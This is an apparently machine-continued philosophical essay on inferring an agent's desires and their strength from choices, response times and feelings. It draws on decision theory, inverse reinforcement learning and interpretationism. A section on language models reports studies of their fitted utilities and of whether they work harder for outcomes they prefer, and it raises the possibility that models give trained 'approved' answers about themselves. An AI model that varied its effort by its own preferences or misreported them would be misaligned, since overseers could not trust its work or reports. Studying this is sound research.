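Savage, who had made the same choices himself, decided that he had made a mistake. The table shows why. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. But in 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that most people who made Allais's choices stuck to them after reading an argument like Savage's. Whether or not these choices are mistakes, an observer who wants to know what people want can't ignore them.

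Another reply is that the table describes the outcomes too crudely. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than winning nothing when no certain million was on offer, and if we count these as two outcomes, the contradiction disappears. We explained the guest who left the last apple in the same way, and the same limits apply here. The observer should look for signs that the person avoids regret elsewhere, for example by preferring not to find out what she would have won.

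The philosopher Lara Buchak instead changes the rule for valuing gambles. On her theory, someone can give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes rather than consider only its average utility. Suppose a person values a gamble at the utility of its worst outcome, plus each improvement in utility multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. If u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 and u(5) = 2, then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 ≈ 0.99. C is worth 0.11² × 1 ≈ 0.012 and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. This person therefore chooses A over B and D over C, as many people do.

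This theory fits more people, but it changes the utilities we infer from their gambles. If Ruth follows this rule, her indifference between the concert and a 70 per cent chance of the holiday gives the concert a utility of 0.7² = 0.49, and the dinner gets 0.35² = 0.12. The step from the dinner to the concert is then three times the step from nothing to the dinner. The observer can test whether she follows the rule by using the ticket with the dinner as a consolation prize. She should swap the concert for it at a 54 per cent chance of the holiday if she maximises expected utility, but only at 65 per cent if she follows Buchak's rule.

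An observer therefore shouldn't rely on the standard gamble alone, since it always compares a risk with a certainty. Comparing two risky options is safer but doesn't remove the problem, because someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may also do so when comparing two risks. The results from the men at Stanford are weaker evidence against Allais than they may seem, because the experimenters left out most choices with a riskless option.

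### Whether the numbers describe the agent's desires

Even if Ruth's choices fit expected utility perfectly, the numbers may not describe anything in her. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that other descriptions fit equally well. For example, we can multiply each of her degrees of belief by nine and add one, so that certainty becomes 10 and an even chance becomes 5.5. The new figures aren't probabilities, because those for a proposition and its denial add up to 11. But if we also say that she subtracts one from each figure before using it to weight the utilities, we predict exactly the same choices.

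Zynda's example leaves her utilities unchanged, but we can change them in a similar way. Suppose we square them all and say that she ranks gambles by the average of the square roots. The concert is again worth 0.49 and the dinner 0.12, so the two steps are no longer equal, but every prediction is the same as under expected utility. Her choices about tickets with a consolation prize therefore can't distinguish this rule from expected utility, although they can distinguish Buchak's rule from it.

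Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, unchanged. Holmes now wants to endanger Irene Adler and knows how, but he continues to keep her safe. A representation theorem applied to his choices will assign him his old desires.

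One can object that such a Holmes is impossible, because a desire that doesn't influence what someone does isn't a desire. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this adds an assumption to the theorem. If such an assumption is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. People act against their better judgment, and many who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. If it isn't empirical, they argue, the account of desire it gives is of little interest. They would rather treat degrees of belief and utilities as theoretical ideas that grew out of everyday talk of confidence and desire, and leave it to psychology to find out how well these ideas work. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that these theorems don't guarantee that the probabilities they construct are the agent's degrees of belief.

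An interpretationist can give a better answer than the theorem alone, because the best account of Ruth must do more than fit her choices. An account that squares her utilities and then takes the square roots adds two steps that explain nothing, so Sehon's principle of simplicity counts against it. The cash machine fails because nothing it does suggests that it would put up with anything, or give anything up, for the sake of its work. This reply doesn't show that choices alone settle what someone wants, but an observer can infer desires without assuming that they do.

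He needs other evidence besides the gambles. If Ruth saves for the holiday, talks about it and is downcast when it falls through, but is only mildly sorry to miss a dinner, that is reason to think her gambles reflect how much she wants each of them. By contrast, someone watching the new Holmes would see him rescue Irene Adler and then look very disappointed that she was alive.

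## Measuring strength from how often and how fast an agent chooses

The students who gambled with their wages at Stanford almost never changed their minds about a pair of options, but most people are less consistent. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites many experiments in which people who faced the same options repeatedly made different choices. The weak axiom would count each of these changes as an inconsistency, but they are also evidence of how strong the desires are, because choices get closer to an even split as two desires get closer in strength. Someone who much prefers tea to coffee will nearly always choose tea, while someone who only slightly prefers it will quite often choose coffee.

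Mosteller and Nogee assumed that a person who accepted a bet about half the time was indifferent between accepting and refusing it, and they used such bets to estimate the person's utilities. In the other bets, the person didn't always choose the option with the higher estimated utility, but chose it more often when the difference in estimated utility was larger.

### The logistic rule

To turn frequencies into strengths, an observer needs a rule that connects them. The logistic rule is a common choice:

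P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) ÷ s))

P(A) is the probability that the agent chooses A over B, u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two options, and s is a positive number that represents how noisy the agent's choices are. This is the exponential rule from the mouse and food-truck examples, applied to two options, with s equal to 1 ÷ β. Rearranging it gives the gap between the utilities:

u(A) − u(B) = s × log(P(A) ÷ (1 − P(A)))

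If we set s to 1, a woman who chooses tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time has a gap of log(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 1. If she chooses tea 88 per cent of the time, the gap is log(0.88 ÷ 0.12), or about 2. If she always chooses tea, the observer learns only that the gap is large.

The rule also makes testable predictions. Suppose she chooses tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, and coffee over cocoa 73 per cent of the time. The two gaps of 1 add up to 2, so she should choose tea over cocoa about 88 per cent of the time. If she chooses it only 60 per cent of the time, the rule does not describe her choices correctly.

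### Strength and noise

Choice frequencies show only the ratio of the gap to the noise, so they can't distinguish a weak preference from a stronger one in an erratic chooser. Suppose the same woman also chooses jazz over folk 73 per cent of the time. Her preference for jazz could still be stronger than her preference for tea. If she doesn't know the bands well and often guesses, her choices about music may be twice as noisy. With s = 2, a gap of 2 also gives 73 per cent, because 2 ÷ 2 = 1.

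The logistic rule also assumes that noise is equally likely to favour either option. Suppose a man cycles to work on seven days out of ten, and on those days he prefers cycling to the bus by 1 unit. On the other three days his knee hurts, and he prefers the bus by 4 units. His average preference for cycling is (7 × 1 − 3 × 4) ÷ 10 = −0.5, so he prefers the bus on average even though he usually cycles.

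Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that preferences can't be inferred from choice frequencies without some assumption about the noise. They give an example from David Buschena and David Zilberman, who found that one set of choices between gambles counted against expected utility theory assuming the noise was the same for every choice, but that no rival theory fitted better than expected utility theory if the noise could vary.

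### What response times add

People take longer over close choices, even when they only have to say which of two numbers is larger. A popular explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which the mind gathers evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, compare this process to a tug-of-war, where evenly matched sides take longer to finish and the weaker side sometimes wins.

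Response times can therefore help separate strength from noise. If both the gap and the noise are twice as large for music as for drinks, the woman will usually feel a bigger difference between two bands than between two drinks. She should then choose between bands faster, even though she splits her choices in the same proportions. This comparison works only if she takes equally long to notice a difference of a given size in both cases.

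Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found a condition under which an observer can identify a preference without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. Let p be the share of occasions on which the agent chooses A. Let F_A(t) be the share of its A choices that it makes within time t, and F_B(t) the same for B. If

F_B(t) ≤ [p ÷ (1 − p)] × F_A(t) for every time t

then the agent likes A at least as much as B on average. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes the meaning clearer. Whatever cut-off we pick, the agent has made at least as many choices of A as of B within that time.

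The proof relies on the assumption that bigger differences produce faster choices. If, for every time limit, the agent chooses A within the limit at least as often as it chooses B, then large differences in favour of A are at least as common as equally large differences in favour of B. The average difference therefore can't favour B.

Suppose the man cycles on 70 mornings out of 100 and decides quickly when his knee hurts. He chooses the bus within two seconds on 25 mornings and the bike within two seconds on 10. The left side of the condition is 25 ÷ 30 = 0.83 and the right side is (70 ÷ 30) × (10 ÷ 70) = 0.33, so the condition fails. An observer shouldn't infer that he prefers cycling or that he prefers the bus. Choices that follow the logistic rule always meet the condition if bigger differences in strength of desire lead to faster choices, so someone who believes in that rule can check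 the condition without giving up any inference the rule supports.

If the noise is symmetric, an observer can also use choice times to infer a preference between two options they have never seen together. Suppose a diner chooses cake over fruit with probability p, and the difference in value averages m in cake's favour. The difference favours fruit with probability 1 − p, so by symmetry it exceeds 2m in cake's favour with the same probability. The choices where it exceeds 2m are her fastest choices of cake, and they make up (1 − p) ÷ p of the times she chooses it over fruit. The time taken by the slowest of these is therefore how long she takes when the difference is 2m.

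Suppose an agent chooses cake over fruit 80 per cent of the time and cake over cheese 60 per cent of the time. The observer looks at the fastest quarter of her choices of cake over fruit and the fastest two-thirds of her choices of cake over cheese. If the slowest choice in the first group took three seconds and the slowest in the second took two, her preference for cake over fruit is weaker than her preference for cake over cheese, so she prefers fruit to cheese. The logistic rule with constant noise would have given the opposite answer.

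### Inferring preferences from time alone

Konovalov and Krajbich asked whether response times could reveal preferences even if the observer never saw the choices. In their example, Anne and Bob each take five seconds to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks. Their equal times don't show which option either of them chose. When the delayed payment rises to $50, Bob takes four seconds and Anne takes six. The increase made the choice easier for Bob, so he was probably already inclined to wait. It made the choice harder for Anne, so she was probably inclined to take the $25.

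Real response times are much noisier than this, so the researchers took the slowest tenth of each person's many choices and assumed that the person was close to indifferent in each. For example, the usual formula for impatience values $x in D days at x ÷ (1 + kD), where a higher k means more impatience. Someone who is slow to choose between $25 today and $50 in 50 days probably has a k of about 0.02, because 50 ÷ (1 + 50 × 0.02) = 25. Averaging the values of k from the slow choices gives an estimate of that person's k.

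The table shows how well these estimates correlated with estimates from the same people's choices. It also gives the results of fitting a drift-diffusion model to the times.

| Choices about | People | Choices each | Time limit | Slowest tenth | Drift-diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risking a loss | 39 | 276 | None | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Money now or later | 41 | 216 | 3 seconds | 0.71 | 0.57 |
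| Sharing money, when the chooser gets more | 30 | 72 | 10 seconds | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Sharing money, when the other person gets more | 30 | 48 | 10 seconds | 0.44 | 0.39 |

At a correlation of 0.71, the estimates from response times account for about half of the variation between people in the estimates from choices, and at 0.44 they account for about a fifth. These results are impressive for a method that ignores what people chose, but the estimates are not accurate enough to rely on for one person. A random tenth of the choices predicted nothing useful. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* reports closer agreement, with nearly identical estimates of impatience from response times and from choices.

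Response times are probably more useful as an addition to choices. In another of Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments, 61 people began by deciding whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Among the 44 who refused, those who took longer were generally less averse to losses over 30 choices (rank correlation 0.43). When people in the other risk experiment faced the same question twice, they had taken a median of 2.36 seconds to make the choices they later reversed, compared with 1.4 seconds for those they repeated.

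A choice can be slow even when the desires behind it aren't close in strength. Complicated options and larger stakes can also affect how long people take, and people speed up with practice. Some people press buttons more slowly or think more carefully than others. If Martin took an hour to choose between the match and the concert, he may have been looking up train times. Konovalov and Krajbich add that their method may not work for decisions that take much longer than the few seconds typical of their experiments. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) also describes response times as a noisy and often confounded sign of strength. Comparisons are safest between one person's times on similar questions, after some practice.

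### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times without boring it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. Each question described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which the model would prefer. The model had to answer with one letter. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They then fitted utilities with a relative of the logistic rule:

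P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of its noise, and Φ uses the normal curve to turn the result into a probability. This rule allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, but assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent for each outcome.

Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence by how decisively a model chose and how often its preferences formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. For the largest models, less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples were cycles. They also tested whether the fitted utilities predicted choices that hadn't been used in the fitting, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4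 per cent of such choices on average.

These figures are good evidence that the models' choices fit a ranking, but weaker evidence of how strong the models' preferences are. Accuracy here depends only on which option the model chooses more often, so utilities in the right order but with the wrong gaps between them could be just as accurate.

The experimenter also controls part of the noise through a setting called temperature. Raising it makes a model give its less likely answers more often. When the answer is a single letter, temperature works like s in the logistic rule. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between the average utilities at different temperatures, but a correlation would be perfect even if every gap between utilities had halved. Response times can't help separate strength from noise here, because a model that answers with one letter does about the same amount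 of computation however close the choice is.

A single ranking may not be enough either. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Suppose a model usually chooses A over B and B over C. If its choices come from a single set of utilities with independent noise of the same form, it will choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. One model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

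Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several internally consistent rankings. If it ranks the options ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. But several rankings also seemed necessary to fit some models' answers about city populations, where there is a right answer. So several rankings may reflect different ways of getting a question wrong rather than several sets of values.

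This result is compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. A model that chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent, breaks Chawla and colleagues' rule without producing a cycle. Chawla and colleagues also tested fairly small models, and Mazeika and colleagues found that smaller models were less coherent.

### Telling a preference from an effect of the question

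Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. We can add this to the logistic rule as a bonus, b, for the first option. Suppose s is 1 and a model chooses x 88 per cent of the time when x comes first, but 50 per cent when it comes second. Then u(x) − u(y) + b = 2 and u(x) − u(y) − b = 0, so the gap and the bonus are both 1. An experimenter who always put x first would have concluded that the gap was 2.

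Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. They interpret this as expressing indifference, and averaging the two orders made their utilities better at predicting choices. But a strong enough bonus for the first option can hide a real preference. If x's utility is higher by 1 and the bonus is 5, the model would choose x more than 99 per cent of the time when it came first and 2 per cent when it came second, which averages to about 51 per cent. GPT-4o also chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, whichever option came first. Its choices therefore respond to the amount of money, and position matters only for amounts in between.

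The order of options doesn't affect all models in the same way. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) measured how much weight models gave to other people's payoffs. Reversing the order made two of the models look less generous on average and another more generous. The scores also depended on whether the prompt asked models to choose for themselves or to predict what others would prefer. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that order and wording affect human moral judgments too.

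The evidence on wording is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors and changed the labels, and the utilities of the two models they tested stayed much the same. But *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites studies in which giving a model a persona or a few examples substantially changed the preferences it expressed. A persona differs from a typing error because it may lead the model to answer as somebody else would.

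Developers now run similar tests themselves. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of a report by the AI company Anthropic, the company gave its models pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600 and had them choose one from each pair. The best predictors of their choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks seemed. Claude Mythos Preview's choices were more closely related to difficulty than any other model's. *Model Welfare*, from the same summary, adds that this model's stated preferences correlated with signs of emotion concepts in its internal activity.

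The models may have learned in training that choosing helpful and harmless tasks is the approved answer. *Opus 4.7 Part 3* makes this objection to what another Claude model says about itself. Training could also have given the models a real preference for these tasks, just as a child whose parents taught her to share may really want to share. But the objection is a reason to look for evidence of the preference outside the questionnaire.

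Zhou and Ackerman asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to try hard, its work beat the ordinary version 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models were able to produce better work and the judges were able to detect the difference.

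This suggests that the rankings have little influence on effort, though it doesn't prove that the models have no preferences. A professional translator may work equally hard whichever charity gets her fee, even if she has a favourite. A fairer test would be a decision about the charities themselves, such as where to send the money. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict the advice they gave about donations.

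A stable preference should survive changes to the question that leave the options the same, and respond to changes in the options themselves. An experimenter studying a model that seems to like difficult tasks could swap the order of the options, reword the question and remove any persona. She could then make the difficult task gradually less useful to see when the model switches to the easier one. She could also let the model pick from a real queue of work without mentioning preferences. If it takes the difficult tasks there too, and switches at about the same point, the way the question was asked probably did not create the preference.

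## What behaviour cannot settle

Even if an observer knew what an agent would do in every possible situation, some very different sets of desires would explain that behaviour equally well.

### An agent that wants nothing

In computer science, inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. Researchers describe the behaviour as a policy, which gives an action for each situation, and the goals as a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy at least as good as any other. Many do, and they always include the function that is zero everywhere. That function makes all actions equally good, so it fits any behaviour.

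The usual check for indifference, making the chosen option slightly less convenient, doesn't help with someone who is indifferent to everything, because they don't mind inconvenience either.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin. A reward of zero everywhere gives no margin. The rewards need an upper limit, because otherwise multiplying them by ever larger numbers would widen the margin indefinitely (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

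This suggestion is only a rule of thumb, but there is a better reason to reject the zero reward. Under the exponential rule from the food-truck experiment, an agent that wanted nothing would choose at random, so any regularity in its behaviour is evidence against a zero reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a stronger result for agents that follow a known rule of this kind: an observer who sees such an agent pursue the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments can work out all the rewards up to a constant. So this limit is mild, provided the observer knows how well the agent chooses.

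### An agent that may always be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how an agent's desires produce its behaviour. They divide the agent into a reward function R, which represents its desires, and a planner p, which turns those desires into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the agent when p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy.

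Take a man who carries an umbrella on wet days and leaves it at home on dry ones. All of these accounts fit him:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To stay dry, and not to carry an umbrella for nothing | He picks the best option |
| To get wet, and to carry an umbrella | He picks the worst option |
| Nothing | He would behave like this whatever he wanted |
| To take the umbrella on wet days and leave it on dry days, for its own sake | He picks what he most wants to do at that moment |
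| To do the reverse, for its own sake | He picks what he least wants to do at that moment |

In the third account, his desires have no effect on what he does, so we could replace "nothing" with any desire, such as the desire to be Pope, and the account would still fit his behaviour. This argument is the whole proof of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy.

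Further observation can't help, because the accounts already agree about what the man would do in every situation. The counterfactual tests that separated Carol from Steve and the bear from the ball can't help either, because what he would do in other circumstances is part of his policy.

It is tempting to say that the first account is obviously the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They then show that simplicity doesn't favour the first account, roughly as follows:

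1. Take the simplest account that fits, whichever it is. A program that writes out its p and R needs only a few more lines to write out the policy, because it just has to apply p to R.
2. A few more lines will turn the policy into any of the last three accounts. For the third, they set every reward to zero and define a planner that always returns this policy.
3. Each of those three accounts is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest one.

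The second account needs a separate argument. Let −p be the planner that does with any rewards what p would do with their opposites, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed account fits the behaviour whenever the original does. Adding or removing the two minus signs takes only a few lines of code, so the two programs are about equally long. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether the man wants to stay dry or get wet.

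The proof assumes that the observer knows the man's policy and environment completely, so the difficulty doesn't come from ignorance of his behaviour. It allows any planner, however strange. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which the extra lines are few. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true account, but she would have to know the true account first.

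Armstrong and Mindermann think the true account of a person is more complex than the silly ones, because it would have to give the size of every bias, but they don't prove this. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would favour the silly accounts if Armstrong and Mindermann are right, and it wouldn't rule those accounts out even if they are wrong.

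Which account is right matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help. A friend who believed the second account would hide the man's umbrella. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that a helper who can't rule out any reward function has no safe policy. Whatever the helper does, it will fall short of the best result on some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

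### What rules out the silly accounts

Sehon's principle R rules out these accounts, but only if we use both of its parts. R1, that agents act in ways that suit their goals, counts against the accounts on which the man always errs or his desires do nothing, but not against the fourth account, on which he does exactly what he wants at every moment. R1 even favours an account of this kind over any realistic account of a fallible person. We need R2, that agents have goals of some value, to object that there is nothing good about taking an umbrella on wet days for its own sake.

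Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these "normative" and argue that observation alone can't supply them. They add that people must share some of them, because people often agree about who is being irrational. This agreement doesn't show that the shared assumptions are true.

The meaning of "desire" may be enough to rule out the second account. On most theories, a desire for something tends to make a person bring it about. If a man has reliably avoided getting wet all his life, whatever state produces this behaviour is an aversion to getting wet, and it would be odd to call it a desire to get wet.

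Partial errors are a more serious problem. A man who keeps putting off the dentist may dread the drill more than losing a tooth, or he may care more about the tooth and be bad at acting on it. Both accounts describe familiar kinds of people, and neither makes him wildly irrational or gives him a worthless goal. If he sets reminders and then ignores them, the observer still has to decide whether setting them or ignoring them was the mistake.

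### Two people who choose alike

Comparing the desires of two people raises a different problem. Williams imagines two friends who have arranged to exercise together, one of whom prefers walking and the other running. If the preference for walking is much stronger, then other things being equal they should walk. To decide fairly, they need to compare how strong their preferences are.

An interpreter can't tell from two friends' choices which of them wants a walk more, because she chooses the zero and unit of each friend's utility scale separately. Suppose she assigns the walk a utility of 5 for the first friend and 3 for the second. If she adds 10 to all of the second friend's utilities, they still fit his choices, but his utility for the walk is now 13, which is higher than the first friend's 5.

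Some philosophers and economists conclude that such comparisons are meaningless. Williams thinks there are facts about them, and he describes two people to show what a theory of desire has to explain. Bob hates almost everything, but he hates running a little less than watching television. Bob* loves almost everything, and he loves running a little more than watching television. Each of Bob*'s desires is stronger than Bob's corresponding desire by the same amount, and their lives have otherwise been as similar as possible. Given the choice between the two activities, both go for a run, although Bob is only choosing the option he hates less. They would also accept the same gambles, since their utilities differ only by a constant.

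The example depends on neither man's feelings having changed over time. Someone who had gradually come to hate everything would say that television was worse than it used to be, which would distinguish him from someone whose life had become more enjoyable.

One familiar way to compare the strength of people's desires is to treat the tops of their scales as equal, and the bottoms as equal. This method wrongly implies that Bob and Bob* have equally strong desires.

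Two real people who differed this much might not always choose alike. If both were offered a dreamless sleep instead of a run, we would expect Bob to accept and Bob* to refuse. Williams can stipulate that Bob also hates the prospect of sleep, just enough to make their choices match. But with real people, such offers may show whether someone finds his afternoons worth being awake for, though not whether he enjoys them twice as much as his neighbour does.

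### Lewis's principles

One way to narrow down the possible accounts is to make further assumptions about what people want. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines that we want to know what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, and that we have only the physical facts about him to go on. Lewis proposes several principles that an account of Karl should satisfy. Three of them bear on his desires:

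- *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour. If his arm goes up, they should make it a good thing for his arm to go up then.
- *Charity*: Karl should want what he ought to want. In practice this means roughly what we would want in his place, after allowing for his different history.
- *The triangle principle*: his desires should come out the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

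The rationalization principle excludes little by itself, since it allowed the theory that Josephine went upstairs to get to France. Charity rules out most of the theories we reject. We would want to stay dry if we were the man with the umbrella, so we should assume that he does too.

Charity is convenient, but we also have some justification for it when we interpret other people. Each of us has some knowledge of our own desires without watching our own behaviour, and other people have similar bodies, needs and upbringings. These similarities make it reasonable to infer that their desires resemble ours, even though we are generalising from a single case.

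The inference gets weaker as the agent becomes less like us. Few people would want to live in a snail's shell, so to interpret a hermit crab charitably we have to ask what would be good for a soft-bodied animal among predators. Its biology gives us a decent answer, although what an animal wants may differ from what would help it reproduce. It is much less clear what we would want if we were computer programs.

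Lewis later changed his approach in a way that helps with unusual people. In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he wrote that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that we should consider Karl together with others of his kind. Suppose a certain brain state makes most people look for water. If Karl is in that state, we can say that he wants water, even if an injury makes him run in circles instead. But this doesn't help an observer interpret an agent that is the only one of its kind.

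### Adding felt pleasure and displeasure

Williams also thinks that a good interpretation has to do more than fit someone's choices. It should make the person substantively reasonable, meaning that he wants things roughly in proportion to their worth. For example, Williams slightly prefers granary bread to white, and it would be unreasonable for the gap between these desires to be as wide as the gap between his desire to sit in a warm room and his desire to be tortured to death. An interpreter therefore can't stretch or raise all of someone's utilities as she likes.

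This makes comparisons between people possible but gives the wrong result for Bob and Bob*. They have had the same experiences of the world and have the same reasons to want things, so the most reasonable desires that fit their choices are the same for both. The interpreter would conclude that Bob wants to run just as much as Bob* does.

Williams's solution is to count feelings as evidence. Bob is unhappy to find himself out running, while Bob* is delighted. Williams proposes a norm to connect these feelings with desires. If someone's belief that something is so pleases him to a certain degree, he ought to want that thing for its own sake to the same degree. The same goes for displeasure and not wanting something.

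This norm doesn't make pleasure a reason to want its object, though Adam Pautz has suggested that pleasure might be such a reason. Someone who enjoys the suffering of others without wanting them to suffer breaks the norm, but he should stop enjoying it rather than start wanting it. Similarly, honest criticism of our work can hurt even when we want to hear it. Williams thinks we should then try to let go of the hurt and keep the desire.

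An interpreter of Bob* has to choose between giving him moderate desires, which would be in proportion to the real worth of running and television, and stronger desires, which would match his delight. Williams ranks coherence among a person's own attitudes above wanting things in proportion to their worth, so he chooses the stronger desires. Bob's feelings support weaker ones, so Williams's ranking implies that Bob* has stronger desires than Bob.

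There are good independent reasons to take feelings into account. We constantly judge what people want by how they react to news, and Wu and colleagues found that observers can infer desires and beliefs together from emotional reactions. But to compare degrees, Williams needs feelings and desires to match exactly, and that requirement is harder to justify. He supports it with Shelly Kagan's view that a person's well-being consists in enjoying what is good. As Williams acknowledges, Kagan requires only a certain minimum of enjoyment and sees nothing wrong with enjoying a good thing more than that.

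People's feelings also often fail to match their desires. In an example Williams discusses, Sally devotes much of her life to campaigning against climate change, but she feels more intense anger when somebody jumps a queue. Williams replies that part of the difference is in how agitated she feels, which is separate from how unpleasant the feeling is. He thinks any remaining mismatch is a mild form of irrationality. This seems right, but it means that an observer who inferred Sally's priorities from her feelings would sometimes get them badly wrong.

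The proposal also assumes that we can compare different people's feelings. Williams thinks that everyone's feelings fall on the same scale from unpleasant to pleasant, just as everyone's colour experiences fall within the same range. People's nervous systems are similar, which gives this some support, but a person who doubts that we can compare desires may well doubt it too. Even if it is true, an observer has to judge feelings from faces and words, and some people smile more readily than others. Williams offers a theory of what makes one person's desire stronger than another's, but doesn't claim to have a way to measure the difference.

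His norm is little help with agents that may have no feelings, because an agent that is never pleased or displeased can't break it, whatever it wants. If a chess program and a grandmaster play equally well, the norm doesn't help us decide which of them wants to win more.

### The shell and the weather watchers

These additions move interpretationism further from behaviour, and two imaginary cases suggest that it needs to move further still. In one, from Peacocke, a computer on Mars uses a stored list to control a body that has no brain.

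An interpretationist who agrees with Peacocke that the shell has no desires can let the interpreter know what is inside it, but Byrne points out a problem. If the shell lacks desires because thinking Martians control it, the interpreter has to know whether the Martians really think. They might be controlled by Venusians, who might in turn be controlled by somebody else, so she could never finish checking. Byrne solves this by removing the Martians from the story. Someone could shrink the computer to the size of a brain and put it in the shell's head, and he thinks this should not change our opinion of the shell's mind.

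The body that remains follows an enormous list. This is very like Armstrong and Mindermann's third account of the man with the umbrella, because the computer stores a policy and no part of it functions as a reward function. If a person goes off sugar, one change in her affects what she buys, orders and cooks. The list would need a separate entry for each of these acts. The body still passes every devaluation test, because the list already contains those entries. So if Peacocke is right, two agents can have exactly the same dispositions to behave although only one of them wants anything.

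Galen Strawson's weather watchers present the opposite problem. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have thoughts, feelings and hopes about it but can't do anything. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker define desire as a disposition to act, and Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) discusses how seriously they take this case. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson that the case refutes such definitions, but he finds little argument for Strawson's further claim that wanting is essentially connected with pleasure and displeasure.

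Someone who defines desire by action could say that the watchers would act if they were able. Milligan warns in *Whimsical Desires* that this makes the definition trivial. If we may imagine any change that would let a creature get what it wants, including giving it legs, then of course it would act.

Williams's version of interpretationism handles the watchers better than versions that consider only choices. If a watcher is delighted to see rain, we make most sense of her by supposing that she wanted it. This also suggests what the shell is missing, if it has no feelings. But his norm applies only to what an agent believes to be so. If a watcher longs for snow but has never seen any, she has never shown the interpreter any pleasure in it, although she may be disappointed each morning to find that it hasn't snowed.

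Byrne raises another difficulty for theories that define attitudes by what an ideal human observer would conclude. There could be creatures whose language no human could interpret, and it seems wrong to say that they therefore have no beliefs. The same surely goes for their desires.

### No fact, or a hidden one

When two accounts fit equally well, Davidson and Dennett are sometimes willing to say that there is no fact about which is right. In a more precise version that Williams describes, a person definitely has a desire of a certain strength only if she has it on every interpretation tied for best. If she has it on some of them but not others, it is indeterminate whether she has it. Byrne adds that this doesn't leave the matter to each interpreter's taste. If two people are physically identical and live in identical surroundings, it is right to say that the same desires are indeterminate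 in both.

The alternative is that desires are inner states and behaviour is only evidence of them. Strawson, in *Mental Reality*, takes all the main candidates for mental phenomena to be "in the head". On this view, two people could have different desires even if nobody could ever tell from their behaviour.

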